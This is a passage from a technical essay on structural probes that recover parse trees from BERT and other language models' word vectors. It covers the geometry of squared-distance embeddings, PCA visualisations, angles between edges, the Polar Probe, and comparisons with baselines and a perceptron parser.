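| Verb particle | "shut down" | about 1.2 | short |
| Adverbial clause | "left" and "rained" in "Sam left because it rained" | about 1.2 | long |
| Passive auxiliary | "was sold" | about 2.5 | short |
| Multiword expression | "rather than" | about 2.5 | short |
| Parataxis (clauses side by side) | "left" and "said" in "Sam left, Kim said" | about 2.5 | long |

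Confusion between the two annotation schemes would not explain this range, since passive auxiliaries and adverbial clauses have the same edges in both.

Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that ordinary dependency grammar lacks. The Google PAIR note gives two possible explanations for the edge lengths in the pictures. BERT may represent weighted trees, in which some relations have longer edges than others, or the lengths may reflect something other than syntax, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence.

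Word distance doesn't explain the edge lengths of these five relations well. Adverbial clauses link verbs that are often many words apart, yet their edges are among the shortest, while "was" and "sold" are usually neighbours and have one of the longest edges. Only particles and parataxis follow the expected pattern of longer edges between words that are farther apart. Word distance could still matter across the other relations, but it can't be the whole explanation.

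Weighted trees are compatible with the theorem, but noise could produce the same differences if the vectors for some kinds of word are noisier than those for others. Noise would also explain why all the averages are above 1.

Distances over longer paths could distinguish these explanations. Suppose the squared distance from "has" to "reserves" in the oil sentence is 2 instead of 1. If the edge has weight 2, the squared distance from "has" to "of" should be 3, because the path crosses that edge. If the extra length comes from noise in the vector for "reserves", the squared distance from "has" to "of" should still be 2, and the squared distance from "reserves" to "of" should also rise to 2. The published averages cover only single edges, so they cannot show which explanation is right. The test also would not work on a word with no dependents, such as most passive auxiliaries, because every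 path from the word crosses its only edge.

A probe can recover an edge even when it is long. Vigneaux and colleagues found that multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the relations that a probe on BERT-base recovered best, although they have some of the longest edges in BERT-large. The spanning tree links "was" to "sold" if "was" is closer to "sold" than to any other word, which can be true even at a squared distance of 2.5. The low recovery of adverbial clauses is harder to explain because their edges are short, though the difference in model size may partly explain it.

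In the same study, word distance and the variety of head words together explained about 74 per cent of the variation in how well different relations were recovered. Running the same regression on edge lengths would directly test the word-distance interpretation.

### How much of a tree fits on a page

In the PCA of an exact embedding, the variance along each axis is 1 divided by an eigenvalue of the tree's graph Laplacian. *The Principal Components Analysis of a Graph* applies the same idea to networks in general, starting from the average time a random walker takes to go from one node to another and back. On a tree with n nodes, this time is 2(n − 1) times the tree distance, so the method produces the canonical embedding up to scale.

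For the oil sentence, parsed as a chain, PCA puts the words of the exact embedding here:

| | The | field | has | reserves | of | barrels | million | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First axis** | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.71 | −1.07 | −1.26 |
| **Second axis** | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The words form an upside-down arch, though the direction of each axis is arbitrary. "The" and "21" are 2.51 apart in the picture, close to their true distance of √7, or 2.65. The edges, whose true length is 1, shrink to between 0.40 and 0.61, so the picture uses colours to show their errors.

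In a Universal Dependencies tree, "of" would be attached to "barrels" on a side branch. The words would still form an arch, but the two axes would capture 74 per cent of the variance instead of 79.

For a chain of n words, the k-th eigenvalue is close to $(\pi k/n)^2$ when n is large. The variance along axis k is then about $n^2/(\pi^2k^2)$, and the total is $(n^2-1)/6$, so the share of axis k approaches

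$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

This gives 61 per cent for the first axis and 15 per cent for the second, or 76 per cent together. The positions along the two axes are proportional to cos θ and cos 2θ, where θ runs from 0 to 180 degrees along the chain. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the arch is a parabola.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the same shares and curves for a random walk in many dimensions, which is a random branch embedding of a chain. They wanted to know how far to trust flat pictures of a network's weights during training. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) gives a similar warning for studies of influenza's evolution, because PCA puts at least 60 per cent of the variance of such a walk on one axis, even when every step goes in a new direction.

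Arches are common in data unrelated to trees. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses one in the roll-call votes of the 2005 US House of Representatives, and mentions another in a survey of ecological conditions in Belgium, where the curve followed altitude. An arch is a sign that the points have an order and that the distance between two points grows with their separation in that order.

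This is a problem for the oil sentence, because its words already have an order. If BERT's vectors recorded only each word's position in the sentence, as a chain of perpendicular steps, PCA would produce the same arch. The first five words and "million" would be in the same places, and only "21" and "barrels" would swap. The comparison with random points rules out vectors with no order at all, but word order remains a possible explanation.

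Trees with many branches lose more than chains do:

| Tree | Variance on the first two axes (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain of 8 words | 79 |
| Very long chain | 76 |
| Complete binary tree with 7 nodes | 69 |
| Hub with 5 leaves | 48 |
| Hub with 10 leaves | 22 |

For a hub with 10 leaves, nine directions each have variance 1 and a tenth has variance 1/11. The two axes of the picture keep 2 of the total variance of about 9.09. Because nine directions tie for the most variance, the choice between them is arbitrary. One valid picture spaces the leaves evenly around a circle with the hub at the centre. Another puts four leaves at the ends of a cross and the other six on top of the hub. In a real model, small errors in the vectors would determine which picture PCA produced.

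The seven-node binary tree has a milder form of the same problem. The first axis separates the two halves of the tree, but the directions that separate the two pairs of leaves have equal variance, so the second axis can spread one pair apart and leave the other drawn as a single point. Two sentences with the same tree can therefore look different, even if the model embeds both exactly.

### The missing comparison

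A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Coenen and colleagues objected that the parse tree figures showed only one or two sentences, and asked how the idea applied to the rest of the corpus. The paper's final appendix has four more examples. The averages by relation cover many sentences, but they describe edges and don't show whether whole trees have the right shape.

Even with more examples, the pictures would have a deeper problem, because the vectors had already passed through Hewitt and Manning's probe and so were likely to resemble a tree to some extent. Coenen and colleagues also do not state whether the sentences they drew came from the probe's training set. Their random branch embeddings and random points show what ideal trees and unstructured points look like, but neither shows how tree-like a trained probe can make vectors from a model that has learned nothing about language. Testing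 that would require training a probe on an untrained model and drawing the same sentences.

Hewitt and Manning ran a close equivalent but did not draw it this way. They passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights and trained a probe on the output. The probe reached a UUAS of 59.8 and a distance Spearman of 0.73, compared with 81.7 and 0.87 for layer 16 of BERT-large. BERT's vectors clearly contain more syntax than those of the untrained network, whose trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with a few simple changes. However, a flat picture of the oil sentence from the untrained network could well show the same arch, since PCA keeps the long distances and loses most of the detail that separates the two models.

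Limisiewicz and Mareček used a different control, training probes on randomly generated trees to see how much a probe could memorise. This tests for overfitting, but it doesn't show how much of a real parse tree a probe can build from word order.

### Later pictures

Chen and colleagues provide one of the missing controls. They used PCA to draw the trees that Euclidean and hyperbolic probes produce for "it was a pretty wild day", and report that the tree from ELMo's context-free vectors "looks meaningless". This shows that a probe cannot produce a convincing tree from every set of vectors. But context-free vectors also lack information about word order, so an untrained network that does record word order would be a harder test.

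Chen and colleagues also found that the hyperbolic picture was better organised, with the root, "day", at the centre and the other words arranged around it by depth. They had trained these probes on depth as well as distance, so the probes had learned to put the root at the centre. PCA also puts the Euclidean picture at a disadvantage. Even an exact Pythagorean embedding of this six-word tree would keep only 66 per cent of its variance on two axes, and the second axis would be undetermined because of the words "it", "was" and "a". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PCA distorts hyperbolic space too.

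Pal and Pawar instead compared layers of BERT-base. They coloured each edge that their probe predicted by the ratio of probe distance to tree distance. At layer 3, the edges mostly joined neighbouring words, which is another reason to compare any picture with plain word order. The colours are hard to interpret because Pal and Pawar treat a high ratio as a strong connection, although it means that the words are further apart than the tree requires.

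Hewitt and Manning avoided projection by drawing the full table of distances as a grid of light and dark squares. The Stanford NLP Group used such grids for four sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close in the probe space in all four sentences, although the recovered trees contained mistakes such as attaching "the" to a verb.

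Diego-Simón and colleagues come closest to answering the reviewer, with pictures from Llama 2 and Mistral. They wrote 100 sentences with the same structure and plotted the whole distribution of points for each grammatical role, along with its average position. Each sentence had a short version, such as "The book fascinates my teacher", and longer versions with a clause after "book". In "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", seven words separate "book" from "fascinates", but the words of the main phrase formed a virtually identical shape in the longer versions.

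Tree distance, unlike word order, predicts this result. The added clause attaches to "book", so it leaves every tree distance within the main phrase unchanged, even though it puts "book" and "fascinates", which were neighbours, eight words apart. However, the Polar Probe's training also rewards parallel edges for the same grammatical relation, which would make the shapes more alike. When Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on a model with random weights, it did no better than chance at telling relations apart. That score depends only on the directions of the edges, so it doesn't measure how tree-like the distances from an untrained model would be.

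## Do the edges in real models have the angles that the construction requires?

If a probe's squared distances match a sentence's parse tree exactly, the tree's edges are all perpendicular to one another in the probe space. This holds even for edges with the same grammatical relation, such as those linking a noun to two adjectives that modify it. But several studies have found that edges with the same relation tend to point the same way.

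Both can be true as long as no relation occurs twice in a sentence, because the theorem restricts only edges within one sentence. In the oil sentence, each of the seven edges has a different relation in the Stanford scheme. A model could give every relation one fixed direction, perpendicular to all the others, and still reproduce this tree exactly. "The cat chases the mouse" is a problem because both nouns have an article, so two edges would have the same direction.

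### What angles to expect without a tree

No published study seems to report the angles between edges of the same sentence. They would be easy to measure, but unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so right angles could be very weak evidence for the construction. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* raises a similar objection to research on how models represent categories such as "animal" and "mammal", arguing that the right angles reported there occur "practically everywhere".

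Edges that share a word give a better test. Three random points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. If the word vectors were random, two edges that meet at a word would therefore be about 60 degrees apart, not the 90 degrees that a Pythagorean embedding requires.

Noise in the word vectors would give an angle in between. Two edges that share a word both contain the error in that word's position, which makes the angle between them smaller. If all words are equally noisy and the average squared length of an edge is L, the cosine of the angle is about (L − 1)/(2L). The average squared lengths that Coenen and colleagues measured in BERT, from 1.2 to 2.5, would then correspond to angles of about 85 to 73 degrees.

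### Clusters of edges in multilingual BERT

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) studied the directions of edges in a BERT model trained on text in 104 languages. They fitted 32-dimensional structural probes and subtracted each dependent's vector from its head's vector in the probe space. They then plotted the differences in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together.

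The differences formed clusters that largely matched the relation labels of Universal Dependencies, even though the probe was trained only on distances, without relation labels. Edges from different languages shared the same clusters. An untrained version of the model produced much less coherent clusters, some centered on a single word such as "for". *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* (2022) later used similar difference vectors to compare grammatical relations across languages.

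Edges with the same relation could form these clusters without being parallel. An edge joins a cluster if it is closer to the edges in it than to other edges, and a modest shared component can be enough. When Chi and colleagues plotted the differences with PCA instead, they saw no significant trends. Eleven relations account for 79 per cent of the edges in their data, so if the edges of each relation had been parallel, PCA would probably have separated the most common relations. The lack of trends suggests that edges with the same relation are only partly aligned.

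Some of the clusters also separate edges that have the same label. Definite articles at the start of a sentence form a different cluster from other definite articles, so the two articles in "The cat chases the mouse" would probably have different directions. Adjectives before a noun form a different cluster from adjectives after it, but this does not separate the two adjectives in "a heavy red box", because both come before the noun.

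### The Polar Probe

The Polar Probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues trains for alignment directly, by adding an angular loss to the structural probe's loss for distances. If e and e′ are the difference vectors of two edges, each taken in the same direction between head and dependent, the angular loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{e,e'} \big(\cos(Be, Be') - \delta_{ee'}\big)^2,$$

where $\delta_{ee'}$ is 1 if the two edges have the same relation and 0 if they do not. The loss is zero when edges with the same relation are parallel and all other pairs are perpendicular. The full objective is the distance loss plus ten times the angular loss.

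This is what the canonical embedding requires for different relations, but the opposite of what it requires for the same relation. The two losses cannot both reach zero if a relation occurs twice in a sentence, because two edges parallel to the same edge in another sentence are also parallel to each other.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, which contains blogs, emails, reviews and other web text annotated with Universal Dependencies. They used vectors from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, and layer 16 gave the best results for all three. To test how well direction identifies a relation, they compared the cosines between 10,000 edges from held-out sentences. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a random pair of edges with the same relation has a higher cosine than a random pair with different relations. Guessing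 gives 50 per cent.

| Vectors | AUC for relation type (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95 |
| Model's own vectors, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar Probe on an untrained model | 50 |

The structural probe's edges still carry some information about relations, but less than the original vectors do. This may be because fitting squared distances pushes edges with the same relation apart whenever they occur in the same sentence, as the theorem implies. The probe could also have discarded information about word meaning or word class that helped identify the relation.

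Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that word class probably explains the model's own score of 80. If all adjectives share a component and all nouns share another, the difference between an adjective and its noun always contains the same vector.

AUC depends only on the order of the cosines, so it can reach 95 per cent without the edges being nearly parallel. Suppose that the cosines scatter around their averages as they would for random vectors in 128 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and that pairs of edges with different relations have an average cosine of 0. Pairs with the same relation then need an average of only about 0.08 for an AUC of 74 per cent, and about 0.21 for 95 per cent. The Polar Probe's cosines are probably much higher, since its training rewards a cosine of 1 and the paper describes edges with the same relation as collinear.

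### What alignment does to the distances

Suppose that every edge has length 1, edges with different relations are perpendicular, and any two edges with the same relation have cosine c. Two adjectives on one noun are then at squared distance

$$\|e_1 - e_2\|^2 = 2(1 - c).$$

In a chain, the two steps add up instead. In "the colour of the lid of the box", Universal Dependencies links "colour" to "lid" and "lid" to "box" by the same relation, so the squared distance from "colour" to "box" is

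$$\|e_1 + e_2\|^2 = 2(1 + c).$$

The tree distance is 2 in both cases, so the distances match only if c is 0. Alignment pulls the adjectives together and pushes the nested nouns apart, so rescaling the whole embedding can't correct both errors. A chain of k such edges has squared length k + k(k − 1)c, so the error grows roughly with the square of k. The last column uses "the colour of the lid of the box of tea", where "colour" and "tea" are three edges apart.

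| Cosine c | Angle between the edges | "heavy" to "red" (should be 2) | "colour" to "box" (should be 2) | "colour" to "tea" (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 76° | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 41° | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 4 | 9 |

In the bottom row, the nested nouns lie on a straight line, so ordinary distance (exponent 1) matches the tree and squared distance (exponent 2) does not. But edges with different relations still meet at right angles, where only squared distance matches the tree. With one fixed direction per relation, no single exponent can fit a phrase that contains both a straight chain and a right-angled corner, such as "the red lid of the box of tea".

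The conflict also affects edges that do not meet. The two articles in "The cat chases the mouse" are four edges apart in the tree, but their squared distance is 4 − 2c, which falls to 2 if the edges joining them to their nouns are parallel.

### Does alignment cost accuracy?

Diego-Simón and colleagues compared the UUAS of the two probes and found that the Polar Probe matches the structural probe. They plot the scores across the layers of Llama-2-7B but don't give the numbers, so a slightly lower score for the Polar Probe would be hard to see.

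Most of these distortions would not change the UUAS anyway. Stretching a chain leaves neighbouring words closest to each other, so the spanning tree stays the same. The two articles do not change it either, since their squared distance never falls below 2. The tree goes wrong most easily when two dependents of the same head share a relation, because a cosine above 0.5 between their edges puts them closer to each other than to the head. The spanning tree then joins "heavy" to "red" and loses one of the two correct edges. Lists would have the same problem, because Universal Dependencies attaches every later item to the first by the same relation. But a verb usually has only one subject and one object, and a noun usually has only one article. Words farther apart in the tree can also get too close if the path between them goes up and down through the same relations, but this takes a cosine above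 0.75.

The distance Spearman would be more informative, but the 2024 paper does not report it. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* compares the two probes on sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". As the gap widens, the Polar Probe's accuracy on the subject–verb edge falls more slowly than the structural probe's. Alignment therefore does not visibly reduce accuracy on this edge, but the verb has only one subject, so there is no second subject edge to conflict with it.

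The same study also tests sentences that would answer this question, such as "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves", where two edges with the same relation lead from "mouse" to "cat" to "fox". The squared distance from "mouse" to "fox" should be 2 if the edges are perpendicular and 4 if they are parallel. The study reports which edges the probes recover, but not these distances.

### Directions that are only partly shared

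Edges with the same relation can share part of their direction and still be exactly perpendicular. Put the common direction for adjectives along the first coordinate axis, and give the two adjectives on "box" the edges

$$e_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad e_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1).$$

Each edge is at 45 degrees to the common direction, but the two edges are at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between the adjectives is 2, as the tree requires. If every other relation uses other dimensions, the first coordinate is enough to identify an adjective without error.

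The more often a relation occurs in a sentence, the less closely its edges can all align with a common direction. For k perpendicular unit vectors, the squares of their cosines with any one direction add up to at most 1. If all k edges make the same angle with that direction, each cosine is at most 1/√k, so the angle is at least 45 degrees for two edges, about 55 for three and 60 for four. Even at these angles, comparing each edge with the common direction of every relation could give the right label every time, so accurate labels are compatible with an exact Pythagorean embedding.

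This works only if a model gives repeated edges different second components, such as the 1 and −1 above. The difference could come from word order. Chi and colleagues found a separate cluster for articles at the start of a sentence, which would fit this arrangement, though position could affect an edge's direction for other reasons.

The Polar Probe's training discourages partial sharing because it rewards a cosine of 1. It also gives little weight to pairs of edges from the same sentence, which are the ones that matter for the theorem. Each training batch contains 200 sentences, so if the loss covers all pairs of edges in a batch, only about one pair in 200 is of this kind.

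A model could also store distance and relation type in separate subspaces. In *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) built DepProbe, which uses one matrix to compute the distances between words and another to predict each word's relation to its head from that word's vector alone. The labels then place no restriction on the angles between edges. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) uses layer 6 for distance and layer 7 for relations in 12-layer models.

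According to Diego-Simón and colleagues, the Polar Probe recovers labelled trees about as well as DepProbe. So a single matrix can recover both the tree and the relation types, but the comparison does not show that the model itself combines them. The matrix could also be reading two separate subspaces and giving the one for relation type a small weight. If that subspace supplied a tenth of each edge's squared length, edges with the same relation would have a cosine of 0.1. The two adjectives would then be at squared distance 1.8 and the nested nouns at 2.2, instead of 2, and errors that small would be hard to distinguish from the probe's other errors.

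Angles at a shared word could help distinguish these possibilities. Noise narrows the angle between any two edges that meet at a word. Alignment also narrows the angle between the edges to two adjectives, but it widens the angle at "lid" in "the colour of the lid of the box" beyond 90 degrees. Word class should affect only the angle between the adjective edges, because "colour", "lid" and "box" are all nouns and the component they share cancels when we subtract one from another.

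### The same conflict outside syntax

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the Polar Probe to structures that a text describes, such as objects on a grid, variables in order of size and family trees. The paper acknowledges that fixed directions cannot represent a relation such as "sibling of", because each of three sisters is a sibling of the other two. It therefore gives this relation no direction. Its grid allows only one object in each position, so no object can have two neighbours in the same direction, whereas a noun in a sentence can have two adjectives.

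This version uses ordinary distance, but its loss depends only on the ranking of the distances, so squaring them would not change it. In Llama-3.1-8B, two dimensions were enough for the best score on the type and direction of the relation between ordered variables. A Pythagorean embedding of a chain would need a new dimension for each added variable, whereas a chain whose steps all point in the same direction fits on a line. The result suggests that models can represent some chains with nearly parallel steps, though it does not carry over directly to syntax.

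### One map for depth and distance

When its root is at the origin, the canonical embedding gives depths as well as distances, so it also predicts that a single map can recover both.

Limisiewicz and Mareček ran a weaker version of this test on BERT-large. They trained their probe, which combines a rotation with a scale for each coordinate, on depth and distance together. The two tasks shared the rotation but had separate scales. They also trained the probe to predict a word's place in the WordNet hierarchy, its position in the sentence and its place in a randomly generated tree.

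| Tasks that share a rotation | UUAS (%) | Spearman for depth |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate probes) | 82.5 | 0.858 |
| Distance and depth in the parse tree | 80.9 | 0.855 |
| Distances in all four structures | 80.7 | – |
| Depths in all four structures | – | 0.850 |
| All eight tasks | 79.0 | 0.852 |

When parse distance shares a rotation with depth, UUAS falls by 1.6 points and the depth score barely changes. UUAS falls by about as much when parse distance shares a rotation with the other distance tasks, so the drop is not good evidence that depth and distance conflict. The shared probe for depth and distance also gives each edge a direction, and it found the correct head for 77.5 per cent of words.

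A shared rotation is easy to achieve because two tasks can use different coordinates. After training on all eight tasks at layer 16, the probe's coordinates for syntax and for the WordNet hierarchy did not overlap at all. The overlap between depth and distance is therefore more informative than the scores. Depth used 62 coordinates and distance used 126, and they shared 48. Random choice from 1,024 coordinates would give an overlap of about 8. Most of the information about depth therefore lies in the space that the probe uses for distance. An exact canonical embedding would also allow both tasks to use the same coordinates with the same scales.

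Limisiewicz and Mareček also found that a single coordinate could predict depth with a Spearman correlation of 0.822. This is compatible with a construction that gives every edge its own dimension. In the canonical embedding, a word's depth is the sum of its 0s and 1s, so projecting the words of a sentence onto the direction with equal components along all the edges ranks them perfectly by depth. In a 20-word sentence, each edge has a cosine of only 0.23 with this direction, and the edges remain perpendicular to one another. For one coordinate to work across the treebank, this direction has to be roughly the same in every sentence.

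A stricter test would train a probe only on distance and check where it puts the root words of different sentences. If they all land near one point, moving the origin there gives the depths without any further training. If they are scattered, recovering the depths could require a different origin for each sentence, even if the probe matches every distance within each sentence.

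## Does the theorem explain the probe's success, or only make it possible?

For the most part, the theorem only makes the probe's success possible. It proves that points with the right squared distances exist for every parse tree, but not that BERT's word vectors contain such points. Coenen and colleagues write in the body of their paper that their mathematics "may explain" the shape of the trees in BERT, though the abstract omits "may".

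The NeurIPS reviewer who wanted more parse trees from Coenen and colleagues also objected that the theorem covers only "ONE tree, or ONE sentence". Hewitt and Manning had used the same matrix for every sentence, and the reviewer asked how one could prove that a single matrix would work for all of them. Another reviewer found the mathematics sound but wanted the conclusions drawn from it to be more rigorous.

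Extending the theorem to many sentences is easy if we can choose the vectors, because every tree can use the same dimensions. The reviewer also worried that the same words could appear in a different structure, but this is no obstacle because contextual word vectors change with the sentence. The objection to extending the theorem does hold for BERT, because its vectors were fixed before anyone fitted a probe. We need experiments to find out whether one matrix works for all of them.

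### Any tree from any vectors

For a single sentence, some matrix B gives a perfect tree for almost any set of vectors. Suppose we subtract the vector for "has" from the vectors for the other seven words in the oil sentence. In 1,024 dimensions, the seven differences are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix can send linearly independent vectors anywhere, so we can choose a B that sends each difference to that word's position in the canonical embedding. All the squared distances will then equal the tree distances.

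This argument would hold whatever the vectors meant and whether or not the tree was correct. A different B would produce a tree in which all the other words depend on "million". We could also replace BERT's vectors with eight random vectors and still find a B that gives the correct parse.

One B can fit several sentences perfectly if all their differences, taken together, are linearly independent. A 25-word sentence has 24 differences, so 1,024 dimensions are enough for 42 such sentences. B needs only 24 rows, because all 42 trees can occupy the same 24 dimensions of the probe space.

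Counting equations gives a higher limit. The squared distances depend on B only through the symmetric matrix $A = B^TB$, which has 524,800 independent entries. Each 25-word sentence has 300 pairs of words, and each pair gives one equation in those entries. For vectors with no special structure, the equations outnumber the entries once there are more than 1,749 sentences. The true limit is lower because A cannot have negative eigenvalues.

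The Penn Treebank far exceeds both limits. Vigneaux and colleagues count about 800,000 edges between words in its training sentences, as many as 33,000 sentences of 25 words would have. The test sentences contain another 47,000, which are not used to fit B. A high score on the test sentences cannot come from the freedom to choose B, so BERT's vectors must have some regularity that holds across sentences.

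A probe does badly without that regularity, as Limisiewicz and Mareček found when they used randomly generated trees as a control. A structural probe on BERT-large reached a distance Spearman of only 0.242 for these trees, even on its training sentences, compared with 0.843 for real parse trees on sentences outside the training data. They suspect that even the 0.242 comes partly from general properties of trees, such as the fact that two words that are each one edge from a third are always two edges from each other.

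Both kinds of tree have exact Pythagorean embeddings, and both probes used the same loss, a matrix of the same size and vectors from the same model. The theorem therefore cannot explain the difference between 0.242 and 0.843. BERT's vectors must already contain some information about the real trees.

### Adding a constant to any table

Squared Euclidean distances can also represent structures other than trees. For any symmetric table of numbers with zeros on the diagonal, adding a large enough constant to every off-diagonal entry gives the squared distances between some set of points.

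The negative-type condition gives a short proof. For weights that add up to zero, the sum of $\eta_i\eta_j$ over all pairs with $i \ne j$ is $-\sum_i \eta_i^2$, so

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \eta_i\eta_j\,(d_{ij} + c) = \sum_{i \ne j} \eta_i\eta_j\,d_{ij} \;-\; c\sum_i \eta_i^2 .$$

A large enough c makes the right-hand side zero or less for every choice of weights, and by Schoenberg's theorem the points then exist.

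Statisticians use this method to make non-Euclidean distance tables Euclidean. Documentation hosted by the R Project credits it to James Lingoes in 1971 and gives the constant as twice the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of the table's centred Gram matrix. Chessel and Dray, in *Transformation of a Distance Matrix for becoming Euclidean*, describe a program that finds the smallest constant that works.

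The network of three names and two verbs in "Sam, Kim and Lee sang and danced" has no Pythagorean embedding, but adding 0.4 to each distance is enough to give it one. The names then form an equilateral triangle whose sides have squared length 2.4. One verb lies above the triangle's plane and the other below it, at squared distance 1.4 from each name and 2.4 from each other.

Adding the same constant to every distance leaves their order unchanged. Lingoes (1971), in *Some Boundary Conditions for a Monotone Analysis of Symmetric Matrices*, proved that n − 2 dimensions are enough to reproduce the order of the entries in any symmetric n × n table, whether or not they behave like distances. The distance Spearman depends only on order, so a perfect score is possible for a single sentence with any symmetric table of targets.

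Unlike the five-word network, trees need no constant. For the oil sentence, we could even subtract 0.52 from every tree distance and still find points with those squared distances. But a fit to BERT's vectors may well include a constant, because independent noise in the word vectors adds the same amount to every squared distance on average. In that case, the order of the distances is weak evidence for an exact Pythagorean embedding.

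Plain distance can also match a branching tree if a constant is added to every distance in the tree. Cailliez (1983), in *The analytical solution of the additive constant problem*, showed how to find the smallest constant that turns any table of distances into ordinary Euclidean distances. For the star with three leaves, it is 0.37, which puts each leaf 1.37 from the hub and 2.37 from the other leaves. So plain distance is unable to match a branching tree only when the probe has no constant, as in Hewitt and Manning's.

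These results, too, show only that an embedding exists. If the constant is large compared with the differences between entries, all the points are nearly the same distance apart, and a little noise would hide the order of the distances.

### The theorem and the baselines

Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines meant to provide information useful for parsing without being able to parse. The first joins each word to the next, using only word order. The second uses ELMo's context-free vectors, which contain information about each word but not about its position. The third replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the context-free vectors in the sentence, halving the weight with each word of distance. The fourth is the untrained recurrent network, which has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer.

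| What the probe uses | UUAS (%) | DSpr. |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Word order alone (no probe) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Weighted average of context-free vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The theorem applies to the same parse trees in every row of the table, and all the vectors have 1,024 dimensions. For a single sentence, we could find a perfect B for nearly any row's vectors. The exception is context-free vectors for a sentence that repeats a word, such as "the lid of the box", because both occurrences of "the" have the same vector and no matrix can separate them.

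Hewitt and Manning wrote that suitable transformations exist for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines". This is true only if a single matrix has to work for every sentence. The theorem gives no reason to expect BERT-large to beat the untrained network by 22.7 points, so that lead must come from what BERT learned from text. Still, the untrained network already recovers almost three quarters as many edges as BERT does.

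Larger vectors do not produce better trees either. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers, enough to fit 170 arbitrary sentences of 25 words instead of 42. Yet Vigneaux and colleagues report a best UUAS of 78.3 for GPT-J, against 81.5 for BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 numbers.

### A parser with the same matrix

If the probe's success depended on squared distances matching tree distances, a probe trained to match them should also recover the tree best. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this by keeping the matrix B and changing what it was trained to do. They replaced Hewitt and Manning's loss with one from a traditional parser, the structured perceptron:

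$$\sum_{(i,j) \in T} d_B(w_i, w_j) \;-\; \min_{T'} \sum_{(i,j) \in T'} d_B(w_i, w_j),$$

where T is the true tree and T′ ranges over all trees on the same words. The first sum is the total length of the true edges in the probe space, and the second is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. The loss is zero when the true tree has the smallest total length, whatever the individual distances are.

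The parser and the structural probe were both fitted to the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages: Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance Spearman correlation in all nine.

As with the RBF kernel, a high UUAS does not require a close fit to the tree distances. It is enough for words joined by an edge to be closer together than all other pairs. Suppose that every edge in the oil sentence has squared length 1 and every other pair of words is at squared distance 1.5. Points with these distances exist, and their minimum spanning tree is exactly the parse tree. UUAS is therefore 100 per cent, but the distance Spearman is only about 0.76, because "The" is as far from "has" as it is from "21". By the additive-constant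 theorem, every tree has an arrangement with one distance for edges and a larger one for all other pairs.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues conclude that the parser is the better tool for probing syntax. By UUAS, it finds more syntax in the same vectors with a matrix of the same form, and they see no prior reason to prefer the Spearman correlation of distances as a metric. When they recomputed that correlation using path lengths in each method's predicted tree instead of the method's original distances, the structural probe's advantage disappeared, and the parser scored 0.0006 higher on average.

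The other reading is that the two methods test different claims. Hewitt and Manning asked whether the vectors encode the distance between every pair of words, but the parser's loss does not require them to. The structural probe's higher Spearman correlation shows that the vectors contain graded distances as well as a near-far distinction. A reviewer of the 2020 paper added that a parser is trained with the tree constraint, so it cannot show whether trees arise on their own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances.

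On either reading, the fit is far from exact. If some B reproduced every tree distance, it would also recover every edge. In English, the matrix that comes closest to the tree distances misses many edges that another matrix recovers. This may be partly because the vectors came from the last layer, since Hewitt and Manning got their best results from lower layers. The hyperbolic and kernel probes also changed the UUAS and the distance Spearman by different amounts, so neither score alone measures how well the vectors match the theorem.

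### Grammatical sentences without meaning

In an exact Pythagorean embedding of syntax, replacing one noun with another leaves the distances unchanged as long as the parse stays the same. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They trained probes on ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, then tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each invented word had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so the correct parse was the same.

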